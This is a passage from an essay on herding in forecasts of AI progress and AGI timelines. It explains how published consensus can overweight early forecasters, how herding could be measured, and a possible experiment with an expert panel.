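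The sealed average can be more accurate than the average of published forecasts even if nobody herds. Suppose three people have equally good private evidence and forecast in turn. The first publishes an estimate, the second averages it with their own, and the third works out what the first two knew and averages all three pieces of evidence. Each makes the best possible forecast. But the average of the three published forecasts gives 61% of the weight to the first person's evidence, 28% to the second's and 11% to the third's, which makes it about as accurate as the average of 2.2 independent opinions.

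To detect herding, researchers would also have to check whether people moved too far toward the consensus. Someone whose sealed forecast is 40% and who revises it to 54% after seeing a consensus of 60% has closed 70% of the gap. Over many questions, researchers can calculate what share would have given the most accurate forecasts. If that share is 50%, people who typically close 70% of the gap are herding, and people who close only 30% are deferring too little.

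The Forecasting Research Institute could run this experiment with its expert panel. It would collect sealed forecasts of next year's benchmark scores and revenues, and of AGI, then show a random half of the panel the median answers without any reasons. Everyone could revise their forecasts a few days later. Both halves would see the same news, so any extra movement towards the median among those shown it would come from seeing it. Once the benchmark scores and revenues were known, the institute could check whether those panellists had moved too far. For AGI, the experiment could measure how strongly panellists influence one another, but not how much influence would be justified.

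Without such data, herding in 2025 and 2026 remains unproven. New results and arguments are enough to explain why forecasters changed direction when they did, and the best-known forecasters published reasons that others could check. Copying may still have made the swings larger, especially among people who follow those forecasters. In the deference survey, many such people relied on the same few names, but neither Metaculus's median nor FutureSearch's chart shows whether or how they changed their own dates.
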